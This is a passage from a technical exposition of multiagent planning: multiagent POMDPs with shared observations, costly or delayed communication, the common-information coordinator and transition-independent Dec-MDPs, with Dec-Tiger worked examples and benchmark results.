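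## What changes when agents share every observation for free?

Agents that see the full state don't have to guess the state or what their partners know. In a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP), agents share everything they observe, so they don't have to guess what their partners know, but even their combined observations may leave them unsure of the state. For example, two trash-collecting robots with perfect radios still can't tell whether a distant can is full if neither has been near it.

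The model makes strong assumptions about communication. At every step, each agent sends its latest observation to all the others. The messages always arrive intact before anyone chooses the next action, and sending them doesn't reduce the reward or take up a step.

### One belief for the whole team

With these messages, each agent can do what an agent in an ordinary Dec-POMDP cannot: apply the POMDP's belief update to the team as a whole. Suppose the agents hold the joint belief b, take the joint action a and receive the joint observation o. Their new joint belief is

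b′(s′) = O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

This is the single-agent formula with a joint action and a joint observation in place of individual ones.

All the agents compute the same joint belief. They start from the same initial distribution b₀. They also know the joint policy, which assigns a joint action to each joint belief, so each agent can work out what the others are doing without watching them. The messages then give everyone the same joint observation. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the joint action and the joint observation, apart from inputs that never change, so it is also the same for every agent. This holds at every later step. If the policy included random choices, the agents would have to share those as well.

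The team can therefore plan as a single POMDP agent:

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · Vₜ₊₁(b′) ]

The planner can work backwards and choose the best joint action for each joint belief separately, which it cannot do for the agents' individual histories in a Dec-POMDP. As in an MMDP, the policy splits into one policy per agent, except that each agent uses the joint belief instead of the state to look up its action.

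### The same tables with different information

Giving the Dec-Tiger agents radios doesn't change the problem's tables. To capture the difference between an MPOMDP and a Dec-POMDP, Oliehoek and Amato therefore describe a team problem in two parts. One is the environment, which contains all the tables. The other describes what the agents receive, what they remember and how they choose actions.

| | Dec-POMDP | MPOMDP |
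|---|---|---|
| What an agent receives from its teammates | Nothing | Their latest observations |
| What it remembers | Left to the planner, for example its local history | The joint belief |
| How it updates its memory | Left to the planner | Bayes' rule |
| What the planner has to choose | Memory and policies | Policies only |

If the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, as in a Dec-MDP, sharing them turns the problem into an MMDP. In Dec-Tiger, the combined observations don't always reveal the state, because both agents can mishear.

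### The tiger problem with shared observations

Suppose the agents in Dec-Tiger have two steps and both listen first. If both hear the tiger on the left, the joint belief that it is there rises to about 0.97, just as it does when a single agent hears two matching sounds. If they hear different sides, the sounds cancel out and the joint belief stays at 0.5. The best response at the second step is:

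| What the agents heard | Probability | Best joint action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same side | 0.745 | Both open the other door | 17.89 |
| Different sides | 0.255 | Both listen again | −2 |

With the same probabilities as in the earlier two-step example, the value is

V = −2 + 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 = 10.815

Without sharing, the plan to listen once and then open a door was worth −14.175. The entire difference arises when the agents hear different sides, because sharing then reduces the loss from 100 to 2.

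The best two-step plan is worth −4 without sharing, 10.815 with sharing and 40 when the agents can see where the tiger is. Sharing closes about a third of the gap between −4 and 40. The rest remains because the agents have to spend a step listening, sometimes hear conflicting sounds and occasionally both mishear.

| Steps | Separate observations | Shared observations | Visible state |
|---|---|---|---|
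| 2 | −4 | 10.82 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 13.02 | 60 |
| 10 | 15.18 | 60.51 | 200 |

With three steps, the agents should listen again even if their first two sounds match. Opening a door at the second step would be worth 17.89, but the tiger would then move to a random side. The agents could only listen at the last step, which would bring the total to 15.89. Listening again at the second step and deciding at the last is worth 16.45.

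The ten-step values for separate and shared observations come from Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, who computed exact optima for several benchmarks. The value of sharing varied widely:

| Benchmark | Steps | Value, separate | Value, shared | Seconds, separate | Seconds, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 60.51 | 271 | under 1 |
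| Fire Fighting (three houses) | 5 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 29 | 37 |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | out of memory | 1 |
| Mars Rovers | 6 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 4 | 3 |
| Maritime medical evacuation | 8 | 8.03 | 10.88 | 156 | 1 |

In the evacuation problem, aircraft and boats carry patients from aid stations to hospitals. The search for separate agents ran out of memory on Box Pushing, but the value shown matches the optimum Koops proved.

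Sharing every observation quadruples the team's reward in Dec-Tiger but adds only about 1% in Box Pushing. A designer could therefore solve a small problem with and without sharing before deciding whether radios are worth installing.

### How tractable is an MPOMDP?

Solving a finite-horizon MPOMDP is PSPACE-complete, like solving a finite-horizon POMDP, because each problem can be rewritten as the other. An MPOMDP's tables also describe a POMDP with one central agent, and adding teammates that do nothing turns any POMDP into an MPOMDP. Sharing observations therefore takes the team's problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, which still can't be solved in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE.

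In practice, MPOMDPs are usually easier to solve than Dec-POMDPs, partly because many histories can lead to the same joint belief. Before the last of ten steps in Dec-Tiger, there are 262,144 possible sequences of joint observations. But the joint belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other since someone last opened a door. After nine rounds of listening, this difference can take just 19 values, a greater reduction than most problems allow.

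The tables also grow exponentially with the number of agents, as in an MMDP, and an MPOMDP's tables must cover joint observations too. A firefighting problem in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (Amato and Oliehoek, 2014) shows how quickly they grow. The agents stand in a row between burning houses, and each has three actions and two possible observations.

| | 4 agents | 10 agents |
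|---|---|---|
| States | 243 | 177,147 |
| Joint actions | 81 | 59,049 |
| Joint observations | 16 | 1,024 |
| Combinations of joint action and joint observation | 1,296 | 60,466,176 |

The last row gives the largest number of joint beliefs that can follow from a single joint belief after one step. With ten agents, a planner looking two steps ahead might have to consider more than 10¹⁵ joint beliefs.

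### Searching from the current belief

An online planner avoids preparing for every belief in advance. It looks ahead from the team's current joint belief, picks one joint action, waits for the real observations and then plans again. Amato and Oliehoek built on a method of this kind called partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. POMCP repeatedly simulates possible futures:

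1. It draws a state at random from the current belief.
2. It simulates actions and observations from that state and records the resulting histories in a tree. At each history it picks the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log(N + 1)/n). Here Q is the average total reward after that action so far, N is the number of visits to the history, n is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favors actions that the planner has rarely tried.
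3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds the history and finishes the simulation with random actions.
4. It uses the total reward to update the averages for all the actions along the path.

With enough simulations, POMCP's estimates come arbitrarily close to the optimal values. But a large team creates two problems. First, the planner must try each joint action at least a few times, and with ten firefighters, 10,000 simulations are too few to try all 59,049 even once. Second, POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. After each real step, it keeps only the particles whose simulated joint observation matches the real one. If all 1,024 joint observations were equally likely, 10,000 simulations of the chosen joint action would leave about ten particles. If none are left, the planner must use a cruder method, such as acting at random.

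Amato and Oliehoek reduce the first problem by storing averages for small groups of agents, a technique they call factored statistics. In the firefighting problem, the groups are the nine pairs of neighbors. Each pair has nine combinations of actions, so the planner stores 81 averages at each history instead of 59,049. It then finds the joint action with the highest combined score by eliminating agents one at a time, as in a factored MMDP.

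However, the stored numbers differ from the local terms in a factored MMDP. Each is an estimate of the whole team's reward when a pair takes certain actions, averaged over what everyone else did in the simulations, so adding them counts some of the reward more than once. In the earlier example of three cameras in a row, suppose the planner samples all joint actions equally often. The estimates for the two pairs then add up to the true value plus 3.5 if camera 2 turns left, or plus 4.5 if it turns right. The planner still finds the best joint action, ⟨R, R, L⟩. With the same errors, though, it would choose wrongly if the best plan with camera 2 turning left were less than one point better than the best plan with it turning right.

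Amato and Oliehoek prove that the method finds the best joint action if the true value is a sum of terms for non-overlapping groups of agents and the simulations choose each group's actions independently. For overlapping groups, they bound the loss under further conditions. These results don't strictly cover the full algorithm, because its rule for favoring promising actions doesn't choose each group's actions independently.

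A second version, factored trees, also reduces the number of joint observations by building a separate tree for each group that records only that group's actions and observations. A pair of firefighters then has four possible joint observations per step instead of 1,024, so the planner revisits the same histories far more often and learns faster. But each group's history leaves out information from the rest of the team, and the estimates may never converge.

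In ten-step firefighting problems with four agents, ordinary POMCP did poorly with few simulations but eventually outperformed both factored versions. Factored trees quickly found a good policy and then stopped improving, while factored statistics came close to POMCP's final result. With ten agents, ordinary POMCP did only slightly better than acting at random, and both factored versions did much better. Factored trees did less well in a sensor network that tracked a moving target, because the separate groups lost information about where the target had been.

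Amato and Oliehoek also tested four-agent teams that started with a poor model of their own sensors. They treated the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state, so planning and learning became one problem. In the firefighting problem, both factored versions approached the value that POMCP reached with the correct model and 100,000 simulations per step.

### Keeping track of the belief in larger teams

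Factored statistics still depend on a good estimate of the joint belief. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) combines these statistics with weighted particles. The planner moves every particle forward and weights it by the probability of the joint observation the agents actually received, given the particle's new state. It doesn't discard particles whose simulated observation differs from the real one.

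With many agents, almost all the weight can still end up on a few particles. Galesloot and colleagues therefore keep a separate set of particles for each pair of agents in their version of factored trees, and weight each set using only that pair's observations. The planner draws more often from the sets that better predicted their pair's observations. The method requires the agents' observation errors to be independent given the state and the joint action, and it loses information. Suppose ten agents listen for the tiger, and one pair hears it on different sides while the other eight agents all hear it on the left. That pair's particles would still make the tiger equally likely to be on either side.

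They also adapted a planner whose tree branches on a fixed number of sampled beliefs, regardless of the number of joint observations. On its own, this planner still has to list every joint action, so they added factored values to it.

The new methods handled firefighting with 64 agents, up from ten in earlier work, with at most five seconds to plan each step. Each agent in this version had two actions, so there were about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ joint actions. In a problem where robots search a 15 × 15 grid for valuable rocks, the methods handled six robots instead of two, with 15 seconds per step. The planners without factored values could not run with more than 20 firefighters or five rock-collecting robots.

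The rock-collecting robots move around, so no fixed set of pairs describes who needs to coordinate with whom. Galesloot and colleagues linked the robots in a line or in arbitrary pairs, and the links still helped in large teams. In small teams, planning over whole joint actions worked as well or better.

Results also depended on how the planner searched for the best joint action. Exact elimination worked best for the rock-collecting robots, but Max-Plus, an approximate message-passing method, achieved much higher rewards in firefighting. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) had already combined Max-Plus with factored tree search for teams that see the full state.

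Because an MPOMDP is a POMDP, teams can also use faster single-agent planners. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) introduced an online planner that runs many simulations in parallel without making them wait for one another. This planner was at least 20 times as efficient as a leading parallel one at finding near-optimal solutions. It was designed for POMDPs in general, so a large team would still face the exponential number of joint actions.

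### An upper bound for separate agents

The optimal value of an MPOMDP is never lower than that of the Dec-POMDP with the same tables, because agents that share their observations can still carry out any joint policy for separate agents. They just ignore the messages and earn the same expected reward. For the same reason, a team with instant and free communication can do no better than to share every observation, as Pynadath and Tambe showed in 2002.

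A similar argument shows that seeing the state is at least as good as sharing observations. A central controller that sees the state can use the observation function O to generate an artificial joint observation at each step, with the same probabilities as a real one. By acting on these, it can match any MPOMDP policy. The three optimal values are therefore always in the same order:

Dec-POMDP ≤ MPOMDP ≤ MMDP

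Oliehoek and colleagues prove a more detailed version that also covers teams whose messages arrive late.

This is why multi-agent A∗ can use either of the two easier models for its optimistic estimates. Oliehoek and colleagues' search took about 100 minutes on four-step Dec-Tiger with the MPOMDP bound and five days with the MMDP bound.

### Why the policy depends on the messages

Agents usually cannot follow an MPOMDP policy without communicating. Suppose a Dec-Tiger agent hears the tiger on the left at the first step. The optimal two-step policy for sharing agents requires it to open the right-hand door if its partner also heard the tiger on the left, and to listen again if its partner heard it on the right. Without a message, the agent can't tell which case it is in, and the team's best option is to listen twice.

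The optimal MPOMDP policy can also omit actions that separate agents would need. In the earlier parcel problem, agents that share observations don't need the blackboard, so their best policy never makes a mark, which would reduce the reward, and earns 10. If the radios then fail, agent 2 has to guess, and the expected reward falls to 5, compared with 9.5 for a policy that uses the blackboard.

In some problems, each agent's part of the optimal MPOMDP policy depends only on its own history. For example, two robots might have unrelated jobs, with separate surroundings and rewards that are added together. In such problems, the agents can follow the policy without exchanging messages. The policy is also optimal for the Dec-POMDP, because its value equals the upper bound.

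## What if communication is costly, delayed or partial?

Most real teams can communicate, but doing so takes time or resources. A robot's radio uses battery power, and a message may arrive after its partner has acted. Several models describe such teams, and they differ in how much of the Dec-POMDP's difficulty they remove.

### Paying for messages

A Dec-POMDP with communication (Dec-POMDP-Com) adds a set Σ of possible messages and a cost for each message to the usual nine components. Σ includes a null message, which has zero cost and means that the agent sends nothing. At each step, each agent acts, observes and then chooses a message, which its teammates receive immediately. Each agent therefore needs one policy for actions and another for messages. The team maximizes its expected total reward minus the cost of its messages.

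In Dec-Tiger with two steps, suppose the agents always tell each other what they heard after the first listen, at a total cost of c. Their best plan is then worth 10.815 − c, compared with −4 without communication, so communicating is better as long as c is below 14.815.

Most of this benefit comes from the first message. If only agent 1 reports its sound, both agents can open the door away from it, and the plan has an expected value of −2 + 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. A report from agent 2 adds only 3.315. If each report reduces the team's reward by 5, the team does best when only one agent reports.

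Agents can also reduce communication costs by giving silence a meaning. Suppose the team pays c for each two-way exchange, and an agent starts an exchange only if it heard the tiger on the left. If neither starts one, each knows that the other heard the tiger on the right. The agents always end up with the same information as if they exchanged every time, but the team pays only 62.75% of the time, so this plan beats never communicating when c is below about 23.6. However, the decision to communicate now depends on private information, which makes planning harder.

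### Why messages leave the worst case unchanged

Goldman and Zilberstein found that general Dec-POMDPs and Dec-MDPs remain NEXP-complete when agents can send messages at a cost. If every message costs more than the reward it could add, the best policy never sends one, so the planner still has to solve the original problem. For Dec-MDPs, they also showed how to rewrite messages as ordinary actions and observations. They add one bit to the state to mark whether it is time to act or to communicate. When it is time to communicate, each agent's action is to announce its observation, and its partner observes the announcement.

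Dec-MDPs whose agents interact only through the reward also stay NP-complete when messages are costly. Each agent needs to remember only the state revealed by the last exchange, its own current part of the state, and the time. Goldman and Zilberstein left open how messages affect Dec-POMDPs that have independent transitions and observations but lack joint full observability. The hardness results depend on messages being costly, because free messages turn a Dec-MDP into an MMDP.

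In a Dec-MDP, if agents communicate by joint exchange and every message except the null message has the same cost, no other set of messages is better than the agents' own observations. Each agent needs to send only its latest observation, because together these reveal the state. Sending a shorter message would not reduce the cost.

If shorter messages cost less, a robot on its way to a meeting might send one coordinate instead of two, or only its distance from a landmark. If the latest observations don't reveal the state, older ones can be useful too. For example, Dec-Tiger agents that have listened twice without communicating should share both sounds, not just the second.

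Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, used exchanges of information between two agents to divide the planning problem into smaller ones. After each exchange, both agents know the full state, and each follows a single-agent policy until one of them starts the next exchange. If each policy aims at a local goal, a polynomial-time algorithm can choose the goals and the times to communicate. The method assumes independent transitions and observations. It computes the agents' policies separately, so the result may not be the best joint policy.

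### Messages that arrive one step late

In an MPOMDP, no agent can act until all the messages have arrived. *Tree-based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication* (Oliehoek and Spaan, 2012) points out that some systems can't wait. For example, a device that protects a power grid has to respond to a cable failure at once. In the paper's model, each agent acts on its own latest observation and receives its teammates' observations one step later.

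When an agent acts, it knows the joint belief b from the previous step, the previous joint action a, and its own new observation. The planner therefore chooses a list of rules β, one for each agent, that turn individual observations into actions:

Qₜ(b, a) = R(b, a) + max_β Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · Qₜ₊₁(b′, β(o))

Each agent's rule has to work whatever its teammates observed, and finding the best β is an NP-complete problem even for a single step.

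In two-step Dec-Tiger, delayed messages don't help because they arrive after the last action. With three steps, the agents can listen twice and then compare their first sounds. If both heard the tiger behind the same door, they open the other one. Otherwise, they listen again. This is the two-step sharing plan with one extra round of listening, so its value is 10.815 − 2 = 8.815. The optimal three-step value is 5.19 without sharing and 13.02 with instant sharing.

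Dec-Tiger has 81 possible choices of β, while Cooperative Box Pushing has 1,048,576. Oliehoek and Spaan arrange the choices in a tree so that they can reuse results across choices with parts in common. For two steps of a problem in which robots meet on a 2 × 2 grid, this reduced the running time from more than four days to under three minutes.

### A coordinator that knows only what everyone knows

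Longer delays require more than a joint belief about the state. Witsenhausen had asserted that this belief could summarize the agents' shared data under any fixed delay. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) discusses a counterexample by Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand with two team members, three steps and a two-step delay. With such a delay, a teammate may have acted on observations that the others haven't yet received, so the others have to estimate those observations as well as the state.

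Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a general method called the common-information approach. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the information all the agents have in common. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information the agent might have. It can't choose the action itself, because the best action may depend on the agent's private information.

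For example, suppose two agents see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. An agent can see four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the team has 16² = 256 joint policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, each agent has four prescriptions and there are 16 pairs of prescriptions, so the coordinator compares only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs.

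Over many steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state includes the original state and all the agents' private information, its actions are lists of prescriptions, and its observations are the data the agents newly share. If π is its belief about this larger state, it can plan backwards:

Vₜ(π) = max_γ [ R(π, γ) + Σ_z Pr(z | π, γ) · Vₜ₊₁(π′) ]

Here γ is the list of prescriptions and z is the newly shared data. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every agent knows the shared data and the coordinator's policy and can work out its own prescription. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same as in the original problem.

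The approach covers agents that share their data after a fixed delay, at regular intervals or not at all. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator observes nothing, and π is the occupancy state from the earlier single-planner method. If they share everything before acting, they have no private information, so each list of prescriptions is just a joint action, as in an MPOMDP. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that researchers had already used variations of the approach for particular kinds of sharing.

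The amount of private information determines how many prescriptions there are. With a delay of s steps, each Dec-Tiger agent has s sounds that its partner hasn't received:

| Delay in steps | Private sound sequences per agent | Prescription pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,046,721 |
| 5 | 32 | about 3.4 × 10³⁰ |

With a fixed delay of s steps, these numbers stop growing after step s, whereas without communication they grow at every step. But the number of prescriptions is still doubly exponential in the delay, and the coordinator may have to plan for exponentially many sequences of shared data.

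### Quasi-classical information structures

The coordinator's belief also depends on its earlier prescriptions, because these determine what the agents' actions reveal. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, March 2026) identifies conditions under which a planner can avoid this dependence and find nearly optimal policies much faster.

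An information structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action affects what a second agent knows, the second agent also learns what the first knew when it acted. One-step delayed sharing is quasi-classical. In the earlier parcel problem, agent 2 sees the mark on the blackboard but doesn't learn what agent 1 saw in the boxes, so that information structure isn't quasi-classical.

Liu and colleagues study teams that already share some information under a fixed protocol and can pay to share more. Whatever an agent shares goes to all its teammates, and agents keep the information they have. The method also relies on six conditions:

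| Condition | Difficulty without it |
|---|---|
| The existing protocol is quasi-classical | PSPACE-hard |
| The team's joint observations are informative about the state | Even sharing everything can leave a PSPACE-hard POMDP |
| Agents decide what to share using only common information | NP-hard |
| An action that can't affect the next state never becomes part of anyone's later information | NP-hard |
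| Without any one agent, the others' joint observations still distinguish every two beliefs about the state | PSPACE-hard |
| The planner can find the best prescriptions for a single step in polynomial time | NP-hard in general |

The second condition requires that when two beliefs differ by some amount, the observation probabilities they predict differ by at least γ times that amount, for some fixed γ > 0. When both Dec-Tiger agents listen, for example, γ is 0.7. The third condition rules out the earlier trick of starting an exchange only after hearing the tiger on the left. An agent can still send private information, but it can't use that information to decide whether to send a message.

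The method has four main steps:

1. It splits each time step in two, one for communication and one for action.
2. It adds to the shared information any past action that affected the state, if the agents already share what its author knew. This makes the coordinator's belief independent of the earlier policies.
3. It keeps only a short summary of the shared history. Because the observations are informative, old data soon make little difference to the belief.
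4. It plans backwards over these summaries and converts the result into a policy for the original team.

The running time is at most the largest number of summaries at any step times a polynomial in the numbers of steps, states, joint actions and possible sets of joint private information. If the original problem has H steps, the new one has 2H. The loss from using summaries is at most 4Hεᵣ + 4H²ε_z, where εᵣ is the error in predicting rewards and ε_z is the error in predicting newly shared data.

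For eight particular protocols, this gives a quasi-polynomial running time for any fixed error tolerance. Quasi-polynomial functions, such as n^(log n), can grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

One of the protocols needs no further assumptions. It has two agents, one that shares its information immediately and one that shares it after one step. The other seven need extra structure to satisfy the last condition in the table. For example, it can be enough that one agent controls the state and the reward is a sum of individual rewards. Liu and colleagues also give a version for agents that have to learn the model, with a quasi-polynomial bound on how much experience they need.

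They tested their algorithms on Dec-Tiger and Grid3x3, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agents always shared information after one step and could pay to share more of it sooner. The table gives average total rewards over ten steps, minus communication costs, for 20 random seeds:

| Benchmark | Delayed sharing only | Cost 0.1 per item | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Everything shared for free |
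|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Lower communication costs generally led to higher rewards. The last Grid3x3 result must reflect a poor policy found by the learning algorithm rather than the true value of sharing, because agents can always ignore free information. Standard Dec-Tiger lacks the extra structure that guarantees fast one-step planning under delayed sharing. It is small enough for a planner to check all 81 prescription pairs, so the experiment is a weak test of how the method scales.

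### Suggesting actions instead of sharing observations

People often coordinate by proposing a plan without listing their reasons. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a method in which agents suggest joint actions and infer what their teammates must believe. Their earlier *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022) treated each suggestion as an additional observation.

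Before acting, the planner solves one problem for each agent, in which that agent controls the whole team but has only its own observations. It also solves the ordinary MPOMDP. The team then repeats these steps:

1. Each agent suggests the joint action that would be best if its own belief were all the team had to go on.
2. A coordinating agent keeps a list of beliefs that each teammate might hold, and removes those that would have led to a different suggestion.
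3. It combines its own belief with the remaining ones by multiplying the probabilities for each state and rescaling them to add up to one. If several combinations remain, it picks the one that the most possible histories lead to.
4. It looks up the MPOMDP's best joint action for this combined belief, and everyone carries it out.

In the long-running version of Dec-Tiger that they tested, an agent in charge of the whole team would open a door after hearing a single sound. Each agent's suggestion therefore reveals which side its sound came from. If the two agents suggest different doors, the coordinator infers that their sounds conflict, and both listen again.

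Asmar and Kochenderfer ran each problem 2,000 times for 50 steps, multiplying rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. All the teams in this table have two agents:

| Problem | All observations shared | Suggestions | One agent decides alone | Best published result without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | 13.5 |
| Broadcast Channel | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Cooperative Box Pushing | 222.9 | 223.0 | 199.6 | 224.4 |
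| Box Pushing, 50% accurate observations | 204.3 | 199.8 | 178.8 | – |
| Mars Rovers | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| Mars Rovers, random start | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | – |
| Meeting on a 27-square grid | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | – |

In the standard problems, suggestions did about as well as sharing every observation. In Box Pushing, the scores with sharing, with suggestions and without messages differ by no more than the simulations' margin of error. In Broadcast Channel, one agent's observations are enough to control the whole team, so this benchmark is a weak test of communication.

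Suggestions worked less well when different beliefs led to the same suggestion. In Mars Rovers with a random start, the team's reward was 17% lower than with full sharing, even though the coordinator's list never averaged more than about two beliefs. Even with only two beliefs to choose from, picking the wrong one can substantially reduce the reward. When the agents instead sent a more specific message identifying which part of their policy they were using, the reward rose back to 23.9. In Box Pushing with unreliable observations, the list exceeded its limit of 200 beliefs in 88% of runs.

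The method assumes that messages are free and always arrive, that the agents start with the same belief, and that the coordinator knows how its teammates choose their suggestions. It isn't guaranteed to come close to the MPOMDP's value. The planner also has to solve n + 1 MPOMDPs for n agents, and the size of each grows exponentially with n.

Suggesting a joint action doesn't necessarily take a shorter message than reporting an observation. In Dec-Tiger, an agent chooses among nine joint actions to suggest but hears only one of two sounds, so reporting the sound would take less data. Suggestions make more sense when a teammate is a person, who may find it easier to propose an action than to describe everything they have seen.

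## When is it enough that the team's observations together reveal the state?

Suppose two robots must meet somewhere on a grid. Each always knows which square it is on, but it can't see or contact its partner. If the state consists only of the two positions, the robots' observations reveal it when put together, though neither robot knows it alone. This problem is a decentralized Markov decision process (Dec-MDP), which means a Dec-POMDP with joint full observability. Formally, there is a function J that turns joint observations into states, such that

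O(o | a, s′) > 0 implies J(o) = s′

for every joint action a, next state s′ and joint observation o. In an MMDP, each agent can work out the state from its own observation. In a Dec-MDP, J may need the observations of the whole team.

Whether a problem is a Dec-MDP depends on what the state includes. Goldman and Zilberstein's main example is the meeting problem, and they note that its state might also include terrain that neither robot can sense. The two robots' positions would then no longer reveal the whole state.

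### Why joint full observability is not enough

If the robots shared their observations at every step, their problem would be an MMDP. But agents in a Dec-MDP have to act without sharing, and Amato and colleagues point out that joint full observability does not determine how much an agent knows on its own.

An agent may even learn nothing about the state from its own observations. Suppose the state is either 0 or 1, and agent 1 sees the result of a coin toss. Agent 2 sees the same result if the state is 0 and the opposite result if the state is 1. The agents can find the state by checking whether their results match, but each agent alone sees heads half the time whatever the state is.

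General Dec-MDPs are as hard as general Dec-POMDPs. The tiling proof by Bernstein and colleagues covers them, so they are NEXP-complete even with two agents. Giving the team a goal to reach doesn't alone make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein add a goal state that the agents reach at the end of the tiling problem only if their answers pass the tests, and the problem is still NEXP-complete.

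### Independent transitions and observations

Planning becomes easier if the agents also don't affect each other's surroundings. Stating this condition precisely requires dividing the state into one part for each agent, called the agent's local state. In the meeting problem, the local states are robot 1's position, s₁, and robot 2's position, s₂.

Transition independence means that each agent's local state changes only with that local state and the agent's own action:

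T(s′ | s, a) = T₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · T₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

For example, if each robot's moves succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it in place, both robots move as intended with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The condition fails if the robots can push the same crate from opposite sides, because whether one robot moves forward depends on what the other does.

Observation independence means that each agent's observation depends only on its own local state and action:

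O(o | a, s′) = O₁(o₁ | a₁, s₁′) · O₂(o₂ | a₂, s₂′)

This fails if one robot's flashlight can light up the area its partner is looking at, or if one robot can leave a mark on a rock for the other to find. Agents that satisfy both conditions therefore can't communicate by changing the world, the way the agents in the earlier parcel problem did with their blackboard.

Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues identified this class of problems in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (2003) and extended their work from two agents to any number in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (2004). One of their examples was NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed on opposite sides of Mars. Neither rover could affect the other's movements or see what it was doing, but the value of one rover's data could depend on what the other had collected.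 Another was a group of reconnaissance drones that keep radio silence because a message would reveal their position to the enemy.

### Each agent knows its own local state

In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, each agent knows its own part of the state with certainty, a property called local full observability. Goldman and Zilberstein prove this with the rules of conditional probability, but a short argument by contradiction also works.

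Suppose robot 1 could receive the same observation o₁ on two different squares, x and x′, while robot 2 is on square y and receives o₂. Because robot 2's observation doesn't depend on where robot 1 is, the joint observation ⟨o₁, o₂⟩ is possible in both ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨x′, y⟩. The team's observations therefore don't reveal the state, so the problem isn't a Dec-MDP.

The argument fails without observation independence. In the coin example, once the state is fixed, one agent's result determines the other's. Each agent's observation can therefore be ambiguous on its own even though the two together reveal the state.

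A robot that knows its own square still doesn't know where its partner is, so it has to plan for every square its partner might have reached.

### The current local state and the time are enough

In a general Dec-POMDP, an agent may need its whole local history, partly because the history contains clues about its teammates. An agent's local history in an independent Dec-MDP contains no such clues. Suppose robot 2 is trying to move one square to the left, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. After two attempts, it has arrived with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, whether robot 1 reached its own square quickly or only after several failures.

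This makes it much easier to find a best response. Suppose robot 2's policy is fixed, and let qₜ(s₂, a₂) be the probability that robot 2 is on square s₂ and takes action a₂ at step t. If robot 1 takes action a₁ on square s₁, the team's expected reward at that step is

rₜ(s₁, a₁) = Σ qₜ(s₂, a₂) · R(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over robot 2's squares and actions. Since robot 1's history doesn't affect qₜ, robot 1 faces an ordinary MDP whose rewards change with time. Its best policy only needs to assign an action to each square at each step. The time matters because robot 2 is likely to be in different places at different steps.

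Goldman and Zilberstein proved this for an agent whose teammates also ignore their histories. Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012) proved it for any teammate policies in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*. A planner could therefore start with any optimal joint policy, replace robot 1's policy with a best response that uses only that robot's position and the time, and then do the same for robot 2. Neither change can lower the team's value, so in at least one optimal joint policy, each robot uses only its own position and the time.

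The argument also holds only if the robots' starting positions are independent. If both robots started on the same randomly chosen square, robot 1 could learn where its partner began from its own first position, and remembering that might be useful. Goldman and Zilberstein avoid the problem by starting from a single known state.

Random events that both agents see can also make memory useful. Suppose both robots see the weather on the first day. Robot 2 then goes to a hill if it is sunny and to a cave if it is raining, while robot 1 recharges. On the second day the weather changes at random, and robot 1 has to join its partner. Robot 1 can't tell where robot 2 went from its own position and the new weather, so it has to remember the first day's weather. Goldman and Zilberstein exclude such cases by assuming that every change results from the agents' actions, apart from predictable changes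 such as the passing of time. Becker and colleagues allow for weather in their definition, but they rely on Goldman and Zilberstein's result, which doesn't cover it.

Local full observability alone is not enough, because the agents' transitions may still interact. A robot that fails to move a crate might infer that its partner is pushing from the other side, so its history again contains clues. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) proves that, when there is no time limit, no algorithm can solve every problem of finding the joint policy most likely to reach a target, even if each agent always knows its own local state.

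### Why the problem falls from NEXP to NP

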